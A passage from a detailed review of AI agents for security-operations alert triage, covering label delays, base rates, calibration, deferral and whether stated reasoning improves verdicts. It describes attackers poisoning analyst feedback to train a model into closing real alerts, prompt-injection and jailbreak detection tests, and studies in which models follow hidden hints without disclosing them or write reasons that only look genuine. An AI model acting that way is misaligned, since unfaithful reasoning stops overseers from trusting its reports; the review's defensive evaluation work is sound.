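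The two figures describe different samples, and a few very long intrusions can greatly raise an average without changing the median. Both leave out undiscovered breaches, so they probably understate the delay.

Late labels are still useful for training, but the delay makes recent performance look better than it was. A team that calculates last month's recall will find few misses, because most of them haven't surfaced yet. The delay also weakens a model like AACT, whose features cover the past day, week and month. A correction that arrives after 14 days is too late for the daily and weekly features, and one that arrives after 183 days is too late for all three.

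### Attackers who shape the feedback

The attacker's goal affects whether a missed attack ever gets a label. A ransomware gang reveals its attack when it demands money, while a spy tries to stay hidden, so the attacks in a SOC's training data will tend to be the ones that are easy to notice. Mandiant (2026) describes this split in 2025, with criminal groups seeking immediate impact and espionage groups and insiders seeking extreme persistence. Its executive summary adds that the intruders who stay longest often hide in network edge devices that lack standard monitoring. There may be no alert from these devices for an agent to judge, and therefore no label.

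An attacker could also try to train the model. Suppose analysts investigated 10 of the last 20 alerts of a certain type, a rate of 50%. If an attacker then sets off 80 harmless alerts of that type and analysts close them all, the rate falls to 10%. AACT also uses other features, so this might not be enough to get the alert for the real attack closed.

Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk low, because the attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently and fool the analysts each time. They expect sophisticated attackers to avoid the detectors instead. The risk does seem low for alerts that only an intruder inside the network can trigger, but anyone on the internet can produce failed logins, and a script can keep doing so for weeks.

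### Can intelligence analysts learn from experience?

Some security judgments, such as working out who is behind an intrusion and what they want, resemble intelligence analysis. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis, among other fields, may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the work has real regularities and provides the necessary feedback.

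Older evidence suggests the opposite. Intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of professions in which experienced people performed poorly, and Tetlock's political experts also did badly. Goldfarb and colleagues cite both researchers but give no data on how often intelligence analysts learn whether they were right. Their own experiments concern AI news reporting and measure whether experts agree with one another and with an automated judge, but experts who agree can all be wrong.

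Their claim is about "important tasks", though, and in that form it could be true. Photo interpreters, who do a kind of intelligence work, are on Shanteau's list of real experts. Goldfarb and colleagues also point to Tetlock's later research, in which forecasters did much better with structured methods and regular calibration. So people can learn to forecast political events if somebody records and scores their forecasts. An analyst who names the group behind an intrusion rarely gets such a score, because the group seldom confirms that it was responsible.

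### Which tasks have good enough feedback?

Feedback is good enough to learn from when a team can easily find out the truth about any case it chooses, including the ones the agent dismissed. Malicious files and known web exploits come closest, because the team can run the file or replay the request on an isolated machine and see what it does. Feedback on suspicious logins can be nearly as good, because the employee usually knows whether she logged in. But the team must also ask about some of the dismissed logins, and use a channel that an intruder in her account can't answer. Feedback on phishing is mixed, because the team can often easily check where a link leads, but users report only the messages they notice.

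For most other alerts, the main fix is to investigate a random sample of the dismissed ones. Statistical methods can then make better use of the labels. One of them, positive-unlabelled learning, treats dismissed alerts as unknown instead of harmless. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a version that uses a propensity score, the probability that a real positive with given features gets a label. In the example of 100 attacks, 62 were labelled, so the average propensity is 0.62. A team that knew this could divide 62 by 0.62 to recover the total of 100. But the team can't learn the propensity from the 62 labelled attacks alone, so it needs the random sample or an assumption in its place.

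Differences between analysts can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies cases divided among several people who decide differently. If alerts reach analysts roughly at random, and one analyst escalates twice as many as another, her extra escalations reveal some of the attacks her colleague would have missed, but not those that every analyst dismisses.

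Feedback on quiet, long-running intrusions is harder to get, because even a full investigation of a dismissed alert may not uncover them. Red-team exercises that imitate a patient spy are probably the best substitute, although they test only methods the red team can think of. Feedback is worst for judgments about intent. If an employee copies 4,000 files the week before she resigns, an investigator can establish exactly what she copied and still not know whether she meant to steal it.

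## How much does a confident verdict tell us when attacks are rare?

A confident verdict tells us much less when attacks are rare than when they are common. Even a very accurate agent will raise far more false alarms than true ones, and nearly all of its dismissals will be correct no matter how many attacks it misses. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how severely the rarity of attacks limits any intrusion detection system.

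### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent judges 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. It flags 99% of attacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events (its false alarm rate). On an average day, it flags 9.9 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless events. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are attacks, is therefore only about 1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers:

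P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × recall / [P(attack) × recall + P(harmless) × false alarm rate]

If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and the agent flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, the probability that a flagged event is an attack is 0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.0098. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an event is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by recall divided by the false alarm rate, which is 99, bringing them to about 1 to 101. To reach even odds, the alarm would have to multiply them by 9,999, which, with the same recall, requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

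Better recall would hardly improve the agent's precision. If it caught all 10 attacks, its precision would still be about 1%, but if it cut its false alarm rate to a tenth, its precision would rise to 9%. Axelsson made the same point with a small computer installation that had two attacks among 100,000 events a day. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would still be real. He compared published test results with this standard and found that several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

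His attack rate was an educated guess, and the right figure depends on where in the process an agent works. A triage agent usually judges alerts that other software has already selected, so its base rate is higher. Suppose it receives the 1,010 alarms from the first example and has the same recall and false alarm rate as the system that raised them. It will escalate nearly all the attacks and about 10 harmless alerts, for a precision of about 50%. But this works only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake a company's own network scanner for an attacker, the second verdict adds very little.

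We also need the base rate to make sense of a single probability. The agent that closed the night-time login put the chance of an attack at 3%. If it judges all logins, and one in 10,000 is an attack, a well-calibrated 3% means this login is 300 times as likely to be an attack as the average one. That is a strong warning, even though the login is probably harmless. If the agent judges only alerts, and 10% of them are attacks, the same 3% is reassuring.

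### Why accurate dismissals prove little

Suppose the agent's recall is only 60%, so it misses four of the ten attacks each day. It also correctly dismisses about 99,000 harmless events, so a vendor could still truthfully advertise that 99.996% of its dismissals are correct.

The share of the agent's "benign" verdicts that are correct would be 100% if it missed no attacks and about 99.99% if it missed all of them. That difference of a hundredth of a percentage point covers every level of skill, so the most natural measure of whether the agent closes alerts safely can barely distinguish a good agent from a useless one. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse" and was not concerned about it, because his problem was too many alarms. But it is a serious concern for a team that wants an agent to close alerts on its own.

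### Calibration, ranking and thresholds

A model's probabilities are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with how often the event occurred. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An error of 0.03 means the probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by about three percentage points on average.

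A model ranks well if it gives attacks higher scores than harmless events. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

A perfectly calibrated model can be useless for detecting attacks. If one event in 10,000 is an attack and a model gives every event a probability of 0.01%, its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't distinguish attacks from other events. A model can also rank every attack above every benign event and still have poorly calibrated probabilities. If we divide all of its scores by ten, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but no score exceeds 10%, so a threshold of 50% will miss every attack.

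When attacks are rare, both measures make a model look better than it is. In our example, a model that gives every event a 0% chance of being an attack has a calibration error of only 0.0001. Yixuan Liu, cited by Kisielewicz and colleagues, tested decision models on security decisions and found that a low average error can hide attacks that were confidently labelled safe.

AUROC has a different weakness. It averages over all possible false alarm rates, including many that no team could tolerate. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests on web attacks, the decision models Jev and Clef both had AUROCs of at least 0.993 for every type of attack. But with thresholds set to escalate only 0.1% of harmless requests, Jev escalated 82% to 97% of attacks, depending on the type, and Clef escalated 68% to 91%. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, even Jev's best result would mean about ten false alarms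 for every true one.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured both qualities for Jev on six datasets. I have ordered their results by calibration error:

| Task | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages (WildGuardMix) | 0.034 | 0.963 |
| Unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions (ATBench) | 0.076 | 0.768 |
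| Relevance of documents to programming questions (StackOverflow) | 0.099 | 0.790 |
| Harmful messages (Aegis) | 0.183 | 0.936 |
| Prompt injection (S-Labs) | 0.185 | 0.947 |
| Relevance of scientific papers (SciDocs) | 0.290 | 0.917 |

Jev was fairly well calibrated on the agents' actions but ranked them poorly. On prompt injection, it ranked cases well but was poorly calibrated. Its calibration error also differed greatly between two datasets of harmful messages, so a team can't assume that a good result on one dataset will hold for another on the same subject.

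### The Bonn evaluation of Jev

In the largest evaluation of Jev, Deußer and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested it on 37 public datasets without giving it any examples to learn from. The results show how poor its decisions can be even when its ranking is good.

Jev's answers to Choice questions, where it picks from a list of options, were well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, but the median error per dataset was also 0.028. When Jev's probabilities were off, they were usually too high, and by the most on the tasks where it was least accurate. It got only 58.5% right when sorting short messages by emotion, and its calibration error there was 0.279, although some of that is probably due to bad labels.

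Jev did less well on yes-or-no questions. In one dataset, it had to give the probability that each of 116 texts was a prompt injection. Its AUROC was 0.982, so it gave nearly every injection a higher score than nearly every harmless text. At the default threshold of 0.5, its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 50% because half of the injections scored below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught many more with few false alarms.

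This result comes from a very small test. The published figures imply that it included 60 injections and 56 harmless texts, and that Jev caught 30 of the injections. Its true recall could plausibly be from 38% to 62%. The perfect precision is also less certain than it looks, because a model with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts could still have a false alarm rate of about 5%. If one text in 10,000 were an injection, that rate would produce around 1,000 false alarms for every injection caught. The broader finding of good ranking but poor calibration is better supported, because Messoudi and Mansar also found this pattern on a prompt-injection test with 1,050 examples.

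Lowering the threshold doesn't always help. When Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds from 1,000 labelled examples, the best one for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules) was 0.85, which raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83. For spotting void clauses in German consumer contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold, but Jev still did badly because it couldn't rank the clauses well, and changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking.

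Jev also greatly overestimated the probability of rare events. In some requests, Deußer and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question for each of many labels, such as 28 emotions, most of which didn't apply. Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but "yes" was correct only 4% of the time. They explain that Jev answers each question in isolation, without the information that only one or two emotions usually apply.

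The same thing could easily happen with attacks. Jev's probabilities were too low when about half the texts were injections and too high when few of the labels applied. We would expect this if Jev had no information about how common a "yes" was in each dataset. A SOC can correct for this, but only if it knows its own base rate of attacks.

### When the population changes

Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is used on. If attacks become rarer while attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same, every probability becomes too high. The correction is to multiply the odds by the new base odds and divide by the old ones. For example, Kisielewicz and colleagues calibrated their models as if half of all requests were attacks. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a probability of 90% from such a model should be about 0.9%. An analyst who took the 90% at face value would overestimate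 the probability of an attack by a factor of about 100, even if the model was well calibrated on its original data.

This correction keeps the order of the scores, so it can't help if the attacks themselves change. ModernBERT was well calibrated on the types of attack it had trained on, but how often it confidently missed unfamiliar ones was unpredictable. Across seven training runs that differed only in random variation, it gave between 12% and 51% of Log4Shell attacks a probability below 5%. A team that trained the model once would have had no way to tell where in this range its model fell.

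Harmless traffic can change as well. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev caught at least 96% of attacks of each type, but when Kisielewicz and colleagues tried it on an older dataset of artificial web requests, it flagged 91.8% of the harmless ones. An update to Jev can also move scores across a threshold. When the researchers sent the same 500 requests to Jev 1.13 and its successor, 1.14, the probabilities moved by 0.067 on average, enough to change 19 decisions at the 0.5 threshold.

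A Cisco blog post describes a way to avoid guessing the base rate. Its software converts a model's raw score into a false alarm rate, so a given score might mean that only one harmless request in 1,000 looks this suspicious. A security team has plenty of harmless traffic to check this against, and can predict how many false alarms it will get without knowing how many attacks to expect. The method seems sensible, but it doesn't measure how many attacks score too low to be noticed, and the team still has to recheck the scores when its ordinary traffic changes.

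Messoudi and Mansar tried to limit the share of harmful inputs among those a model allows. If a model were perfectly calibrated, a team that wanted to keep that share to at most 5% could allow every input with a score below 5%. In practice, thresholds chosen by simple methods exceeded the target in roughly half of their tests. Thresholds chosen by a stricter method, Learn Then Test, exceeded it in only 7.8%. This method checks possible thresholds on a separate labelled sample and accepts one only if too few harmful inputs fall below it for luck to be a plausible explanation.

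However, their datasets were between 44% and 67% harmful. Where one event in 10,000 is an attack, a team can meet a 5% limit by allowing everything. It should instead limit the share of attacks missed, which requires a sample with enough real attacks. Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample, as Jev's many misses on recent authentication bypasses showed.

### Knowing when it does not know

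Deferral works only if a model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. Researchers test this with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the answers from most to least confident and calculate the error rate (the risk) for each share of cases the model might keep (the coverage). A useful model's curve starts low and rises as coverage expands to harder cases.

TypeSafe, Jev's developer, promises that higher confidence means higher accuracy, according to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026). The Bonn results mostly support this for Choice questions. On the bank customers' questions, Jev got 79.7% right overall, 88.8% on the four-fifths it was most confident about and 96.3% on the half it was most confident about. On film reviews, though, its accuracy was 99.3% for both the most confident four-fifths and the most confident half. Jev had made the remaining errors with high confidence, and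 deferring more cases did not remove them.

How much deferring uncertain cases to a larger model reduces that model's workload depends on the task. Subramanian had decision models compare written answers and passed the cases they were least confident about to Claude Opus 5.5, a larger and slower language model. On a test of whether answers followed instructions, the combination matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy while sending it only 17% of the cases. On a test of factual and logical correctness, sending Opus 60% of the cases gave 92.3% accuracy, below the 94.4% it achieved alone.

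Deferral works only if confidence values vary. *Beveridge* (2026), a paper by the makers of a rival family of decision models, reports that general language models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. A team can't separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones by confidence, so it has to accept or defer them all. The paper also estimates that the makers' own large model could make 76% of decisions alone while staying at least 95% correct, compared with 59% for Jev. I would treat this comparison with some caution, since the makers ran it.

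Recognising a case that doesn't belong to any known category is harder. Deußer and colleagues tested this with requests to a virtual assistant. Jev had to choose among 150 things a user might want, plus an explicit "out of scope" option. It recognised 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it labelled out of scope were. This is a good result, but Jev still put more than a fifth of the out-of-scope requests into categories where they didn't belong. It could recognise the others only because it had an "out of scope" option, which a yes-or-no question about whether a login is an attack doesn't offer.

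An ordinary risk-coverage curve is nearly useless when attacks are rare, for the same reason as the accuracy of dismissals. Suppose the agent with 60% recall is highly confident in all of its dismissals, including the four attacks. Its error rate on these cases is 0.004%, so the curve looks excellent, but deferral would send none of the four attacks to a person. A more useful measure is the share of known attacks that fall among the confident dismissals. For ModernBERT, that share was sometimes more than half when the attacks were unfamiliar.

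Confidence that is reliable on single questions may be less reliable in an investigation, where each step depends on the last. Deußer and colleagues had Jev play text-based games by choosing one action at a time. In a game of household tasks, it gave its chosen actions an average probability of 43%, but they matched an expert's only 18% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the expert searched rooms in a fixed order, so some reasonable moves counted as mistakes. But in a game about crossing slippery ice, where the researchers could calculate the best move exactly, Jev's average confidence was 70% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Its confidence was much more informative in blackjack, where it could see all the information it needed. When it gave an action a probability of at least 90%, that action was the best one 99.9% of the time.

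### The stated confidence of language models

A developer can get a probability from a general language model by asking it to state one in words or by reading the probability it assigned to the text of its answer. The evidence on which method is better is mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, calls stated confidence unreliable and sensitive to the phrasing of the question. But *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence did better than the text probabilities on several sets of questions.

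Recent language models are fairly well calibrated when asked for a probability. Subramanian had four language-model judges give a verdict and a probability, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. The most accurate judge, Opus 5.5, had the largest calibration error, so a buyer can't infer good calibration from high accuracy. Jev 1.14, a decision model, had a lower error than all four judges, at 0.019, but some other decision models had higher errors than all four, including Clef at 0.132.

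Text probabilities can be much worse. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models on the decisions an agent has to make. Google's Gemma had an average confidence of 98% but an accuracy of 79%, while Clef was underconfident, with 66% confidence and 76% accuracy. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous in security because it lets mistakes through, whereas underconfidence wastes reviewers' time.

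There is less evidence from security tasks, and it is less encouraging. On Messoudi and Mansar's prompt-injection test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a calibration error of 0.262 when queried through its decision interface, compared with 0.185 for Jev. Luna's figure is based on the probabilities the interface returned, which may differ from those the model would give if asked in words.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested how bad confidence scores affect triage, using simulated analysts, older kinds of classifier and a public set of network traffic. They report that uncalibrated scores led to more missed attacks. But the simulated analysts escalated alerts with uncalibrated scores only at 0.7 or above, and alerts with calibrated scores at about 0.09 or above. The lower threshold alone would catch many more attacks, so the simulation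 doesn't show how much calibration helped.

The better models' confidence appears to be more accurate than most people's. The language models in Subramanian's tests were off by four to nine percentage points on average, while people who claim 90% confidence are typically off by about 20. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, and weather forecasters do better than most people.

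The similarities between people and models may be more useful to a security team than the ranking. People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy when they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the same seems to be true of models. Jev was best calibrated on the tasks it was good at, and ModernBERT made its most dangerous errors on attacks it had never seen. A model's high confidence score on an unfamiliar kind of attack therefore deserves about as much trust as a new analyst's certainty about it.

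## Does asking the agent for reasons make its verdict more reliable?

Asking an agent for reasons makes its verdict more reliable mainly when it leads the agent to gather evidence it would otherwise have missed. Thinking longer about the same evidence sometimes improves the verdict and sometimes makes it worse. A rationale written after the verdict can't affect it.

Suppose the analyst asks the agent why it closed the night-time login alert. The agent might write a rationale for the 3% probability it has already given. If she had asked for reasons beforehand, it might have worked through the hour, the country and the device in writing before giving a probability. It might also have searched the logs for new evidence, such as what the account did after logging in. The explanation in the ticket could look much the same in all three cases, but only a search could have revealed that the account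 went on to download the payroll files.

### Five ways to organise an agent

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares these approaches on ALERT-BENCH, its benchmark of replayed attacks. The researchers used 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, including 225 from attacks. They organised the agent in five ways, all with the same search tools and language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

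| Method | How the agent reached its verdict | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Made a few searches and answered in one pass | 3 | 40% |
| ReAct | Chose each search after seeing the last result | 5 | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Ran three ReAct investigations and took the majority verdict | 5 in each | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Investigated, then criticised and revised its own verdict | 7 | 51% |
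| Chain-of-Verification | Investigated, then wrote and answered checking questions | 10 | 70% |

Direct-Prompt, the quickest method, had the best F1 score, at 0.744. The others scored between 0.371 and 0.625. Chain-of-Verification had the lowest score, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Even Direct-Prompt missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), which would be unacceptable in an agent that closes alerts on its own.

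The methods often missed different attacks. All five missed 26, but at least one method caught each of the other 199. A team that escalated every alert flagged by any method would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have had 143 false alarms and run five investigations per alert. So the evidence was usually available, and whether an agent used it depended heavily on how it investigated.

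### Self-review and empty searches

The agent usually became less accurate when it reviewed its own verdicts. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had. Self-Refine increased false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

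Newer models may review themselves better. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on intrusion logs. Self-review gave mixed results, and majority voting improved detection, though it had not on ALERT-BENCH.

The agents also tended to treat an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. None of the five methods checked whether the agent had searched widely enough. But only 211 of the 602 misses across the five methods followed investigations that found no records, so empty searches explain at most about a third of the misses.

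An agent might not lose this habit through experience alone. Investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and the 211 wrong ones, so an agent that learned from the outcomes would find that it was right 82% of the time. In a real SOC, its record would look even better because people would reopen few of the wrong dismissals.

Longer reasoning can replace a search. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases outside security in which a model reasoned that a document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. In other cases, the model worded its query to confirm its existing assumption. The same model without the extra reasoning ran a neutral search and found the answer.

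### AIDA

The researchers then designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among separate roles:

1. The Strategist, a language model, chooses up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and records every result, including the empty ones.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary, working in a separate context, sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict and for specific gaps.
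4. The Judge weighs the verdict against the challenge. It either decides or names the missing evidence and asks for another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a harmless explanation for the activity or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it. In one case, the Strategist was 95% confident that seven successful email logins within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary replied that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

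AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms, and attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt. For a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, that is roughly $330 a day instead of $50.

### Where the improvement came from

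The Adversary and the Judge weren't the reason AIDA missed fewer attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a false escalation to a correct dismissal, and it never asked for another round of evidence. So the Strategist had already caught every attack that AIDA caught.

A smaller test on 300 alerts gave a similar result. The Strategist alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. The full system raised one false alarm instead of five but processed more than five times as much text.

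The Strategist searched better than the earlier agents. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with between 97 and 208 for the earlier agents. It also made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

Its instructions probably account for much of this. The researchers told it to try other searches when the first ones found little, and that a lack of supporting events is not evidence of safety. They also told it that when an attacker scans a system for weaknesses, the alert is often the only sign. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scanning, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They report no test in which the five original methods received the same advice, so these few sentences of advice may explain most of the result.

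### A simpler rule would have done better

Two detection rules, both triggered by web requests that the server had rejected as faulty, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. A team that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Its F1 score would have been 0.989, better than AIDA's 0.958.

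The cue was highly reliable on this network, but the agents had no chance to learn it because they started each investigation from scratch and never found out whether their earlier verdicts were right. A human analyst who worked there and got feedback would probably have noticed the pattern within days. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment was regular but the agents lacked local practice, and reasoning about a single alert could not replace it.

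The same rule might be useless on a busy public website, where badly written but harmless software also sends faulty requests. The rule would also have missed the five attack alerts unrelated to web scanning, including two in which the intruder gained extra privileges on a machine. AIDA caught only one of those five. The test therefore mainly measures how well an agent recognises noisy scanning, and provides little evidence about how well it recognises the quieter steps that follow.

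In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms. The researchers didn't run the other methods on this scenario, so it isn't clear whether AIDA's design explains this result. The choice of model did matter. On the 300 alerts, AIDA's F1 score was 0.952 with the open model Qwen3.5 9B and 0.098 with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B.

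### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning before the verdict can help considerably if developers train a model for it. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) suggested that models might need training on security data and examples of security reasoning. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, tried this at the security company CrowdStrike, using 388,336 Windows detections that people had labelled malicious or benign.

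One model was trained to give only a label, and the label's probability was used as its confidence. Another was trained to reason first, and a separate model read that reasoning and estimated the chance that the verdict was right. CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable with closing detections automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. With thresholds set for that standard, the reasoning system closed 64.8% of the benign detections and the label-only model closed 21.8%.

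This is the best evidence in favour of reasoning, because the detections were real and the test was large. But the system met the 98% standard only on the data used to set the threshold. On later detections, 90.8% of those it closed were benign, so about one in eleven was malicious, compared with the one in fifty that the standard allows. Khanna and colleagues also gave the second model only to the reasoning system, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of a better confidence estimate.

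The second model was necessary because reasoning had made the first model's confidence score unreliable. Once a model has written "thus output malicious", it is almost certain to produce the label "malicious", whether or not its argument was sound.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning on two other tasks, detecting unsafe text and unsupported answers. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But when only 1% false alarms were allowed, one model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. That drop is a serious problem for security, where a useful agent needs a very low false alarm rate. In one example, the model's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of its reasoning. On unsupported answers, averaging the scores with and without reasoning generally did at least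 as well as the better of the two alone.

Without special training, reasoning seems riskier for triage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gave a language model each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. The model filtered out false alarms well but often closed alerts about real attacks too.

### Does the reasoning show what drove the verdict?

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds a test of necessity, in which researchers alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably answering directly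 from the question.

Models often fail such tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed hints without mentioning them. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model couldn't reach the answer without it. This suggests that an agent's stated reasons are somewhat more trustworthy for long investigations than for alerts it can classify at a glance.

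More recent results suggest that the problem varies too much to summarize in a single figure. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models and found that whether the reasoning mentioned following a cue depended on where the cue appeared and how directly it was worded. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. A user asked for a fictional timeline in which President Wilson was not neutral, and the model wrote him as neutral anyway. In 27 of 30 attempts, the reasoning did not mention how to portray him.

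Training can encourage reasons that merely look genuine. When Khanna and colleagues' classifier got a detection wrong, they gave a language model the right answer and asked it to explain why it was right. Some early explanations simply stated that the answer had been provided. The researchers then wrote better instructions, kept only the explanations that read like independent analysis, and trained the classifier on them. The classifier may have learned real analysis this way, but an analyst can't tell whether it did from the style of its reasoning.

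Faithful reasoning isn't necessarily correct either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across models and datasets. An agent might accurately report that it closed an alert because a search returned no results, and still have been wrong to close it. So a SOC has to check an agent's verdicts to know how often they are right, even if its reasoning is faithful.

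### When deliberation makes judgment worse

Explaining a judgment can make people worse at it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who look for reasons may focus on the wrong features. For example, a student might give too much weight to a jam's texture because it is easy to describe.

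The jam experiment was small, and most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have partly forgotten the taste. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, reported repeated failures to replicate a bolder theory, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. Ding and colleagues cite the jam study to explain why they built Bongard to judge without giving reasons, but the study is weak support for designing a security product that way.

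*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence by testing language models on six tasks in which deliberation makes people perform worse. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string fitted. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most of the other models also did worse with reasoning, though usually by much less.

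In another task, which is closer to alert triage, the models had to learn the categories of ten vehicles. An obvious rule worked for eight of them, and the other two were exceptions. GPT-4o needed about 3 rounds of feedback to learn all ten when it answered directly and more than 12 when it reasoned first, apparently because it kept returning to the rule. Networks also have many such exceptions, such as a company scanner that looks like an attacker.

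Reasoning did no consistent harm in the other three tasks, and sometimes it helped. When choosing the best of four apartments from dozens of features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% on the hardest choices with reasoning. People do badly at this task after deliberating because they can't remember all the features, but a model can reread them. An agent can also reread an alert with dozens of fields, so the human evidence alone isn't enough to decide whether it should deliberate.

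These models are old, but more recent results are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested newer models on simple tasks with letters and words. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse on some of the tasks and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's performance.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) found that longer reasoning made models worse at recognising when the given information couldn't settle a question. Models that answered directly recognised this 77.1% of the time, but only 62.1% of the time when told to reason at the greatest length. On questions that did have an answer, longer reasoning made hardly any difference. Many alerts can't be settled from the recorded fields, which may fit both an attack and a harmless explanation. An agent that reasons at length about such an alert may reach a verdict when it should ask for more evidence.

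### The case for requiring reasons

The best argument for requiring reasons is that people can refute a reason in a way they can't refute a score. AIDA's Adversary could challenge the verdict on the email logins because the Strategist had cited the seven logins as its evidence. A score of 95% alone would have given it nothing to check. *Position* (2026) describes testing the reasoning itself by changing the factor that the model called decisive and asking again. If the agent says it closed the login alert because the device was familiar, a team can submit the same login with an unknown device. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

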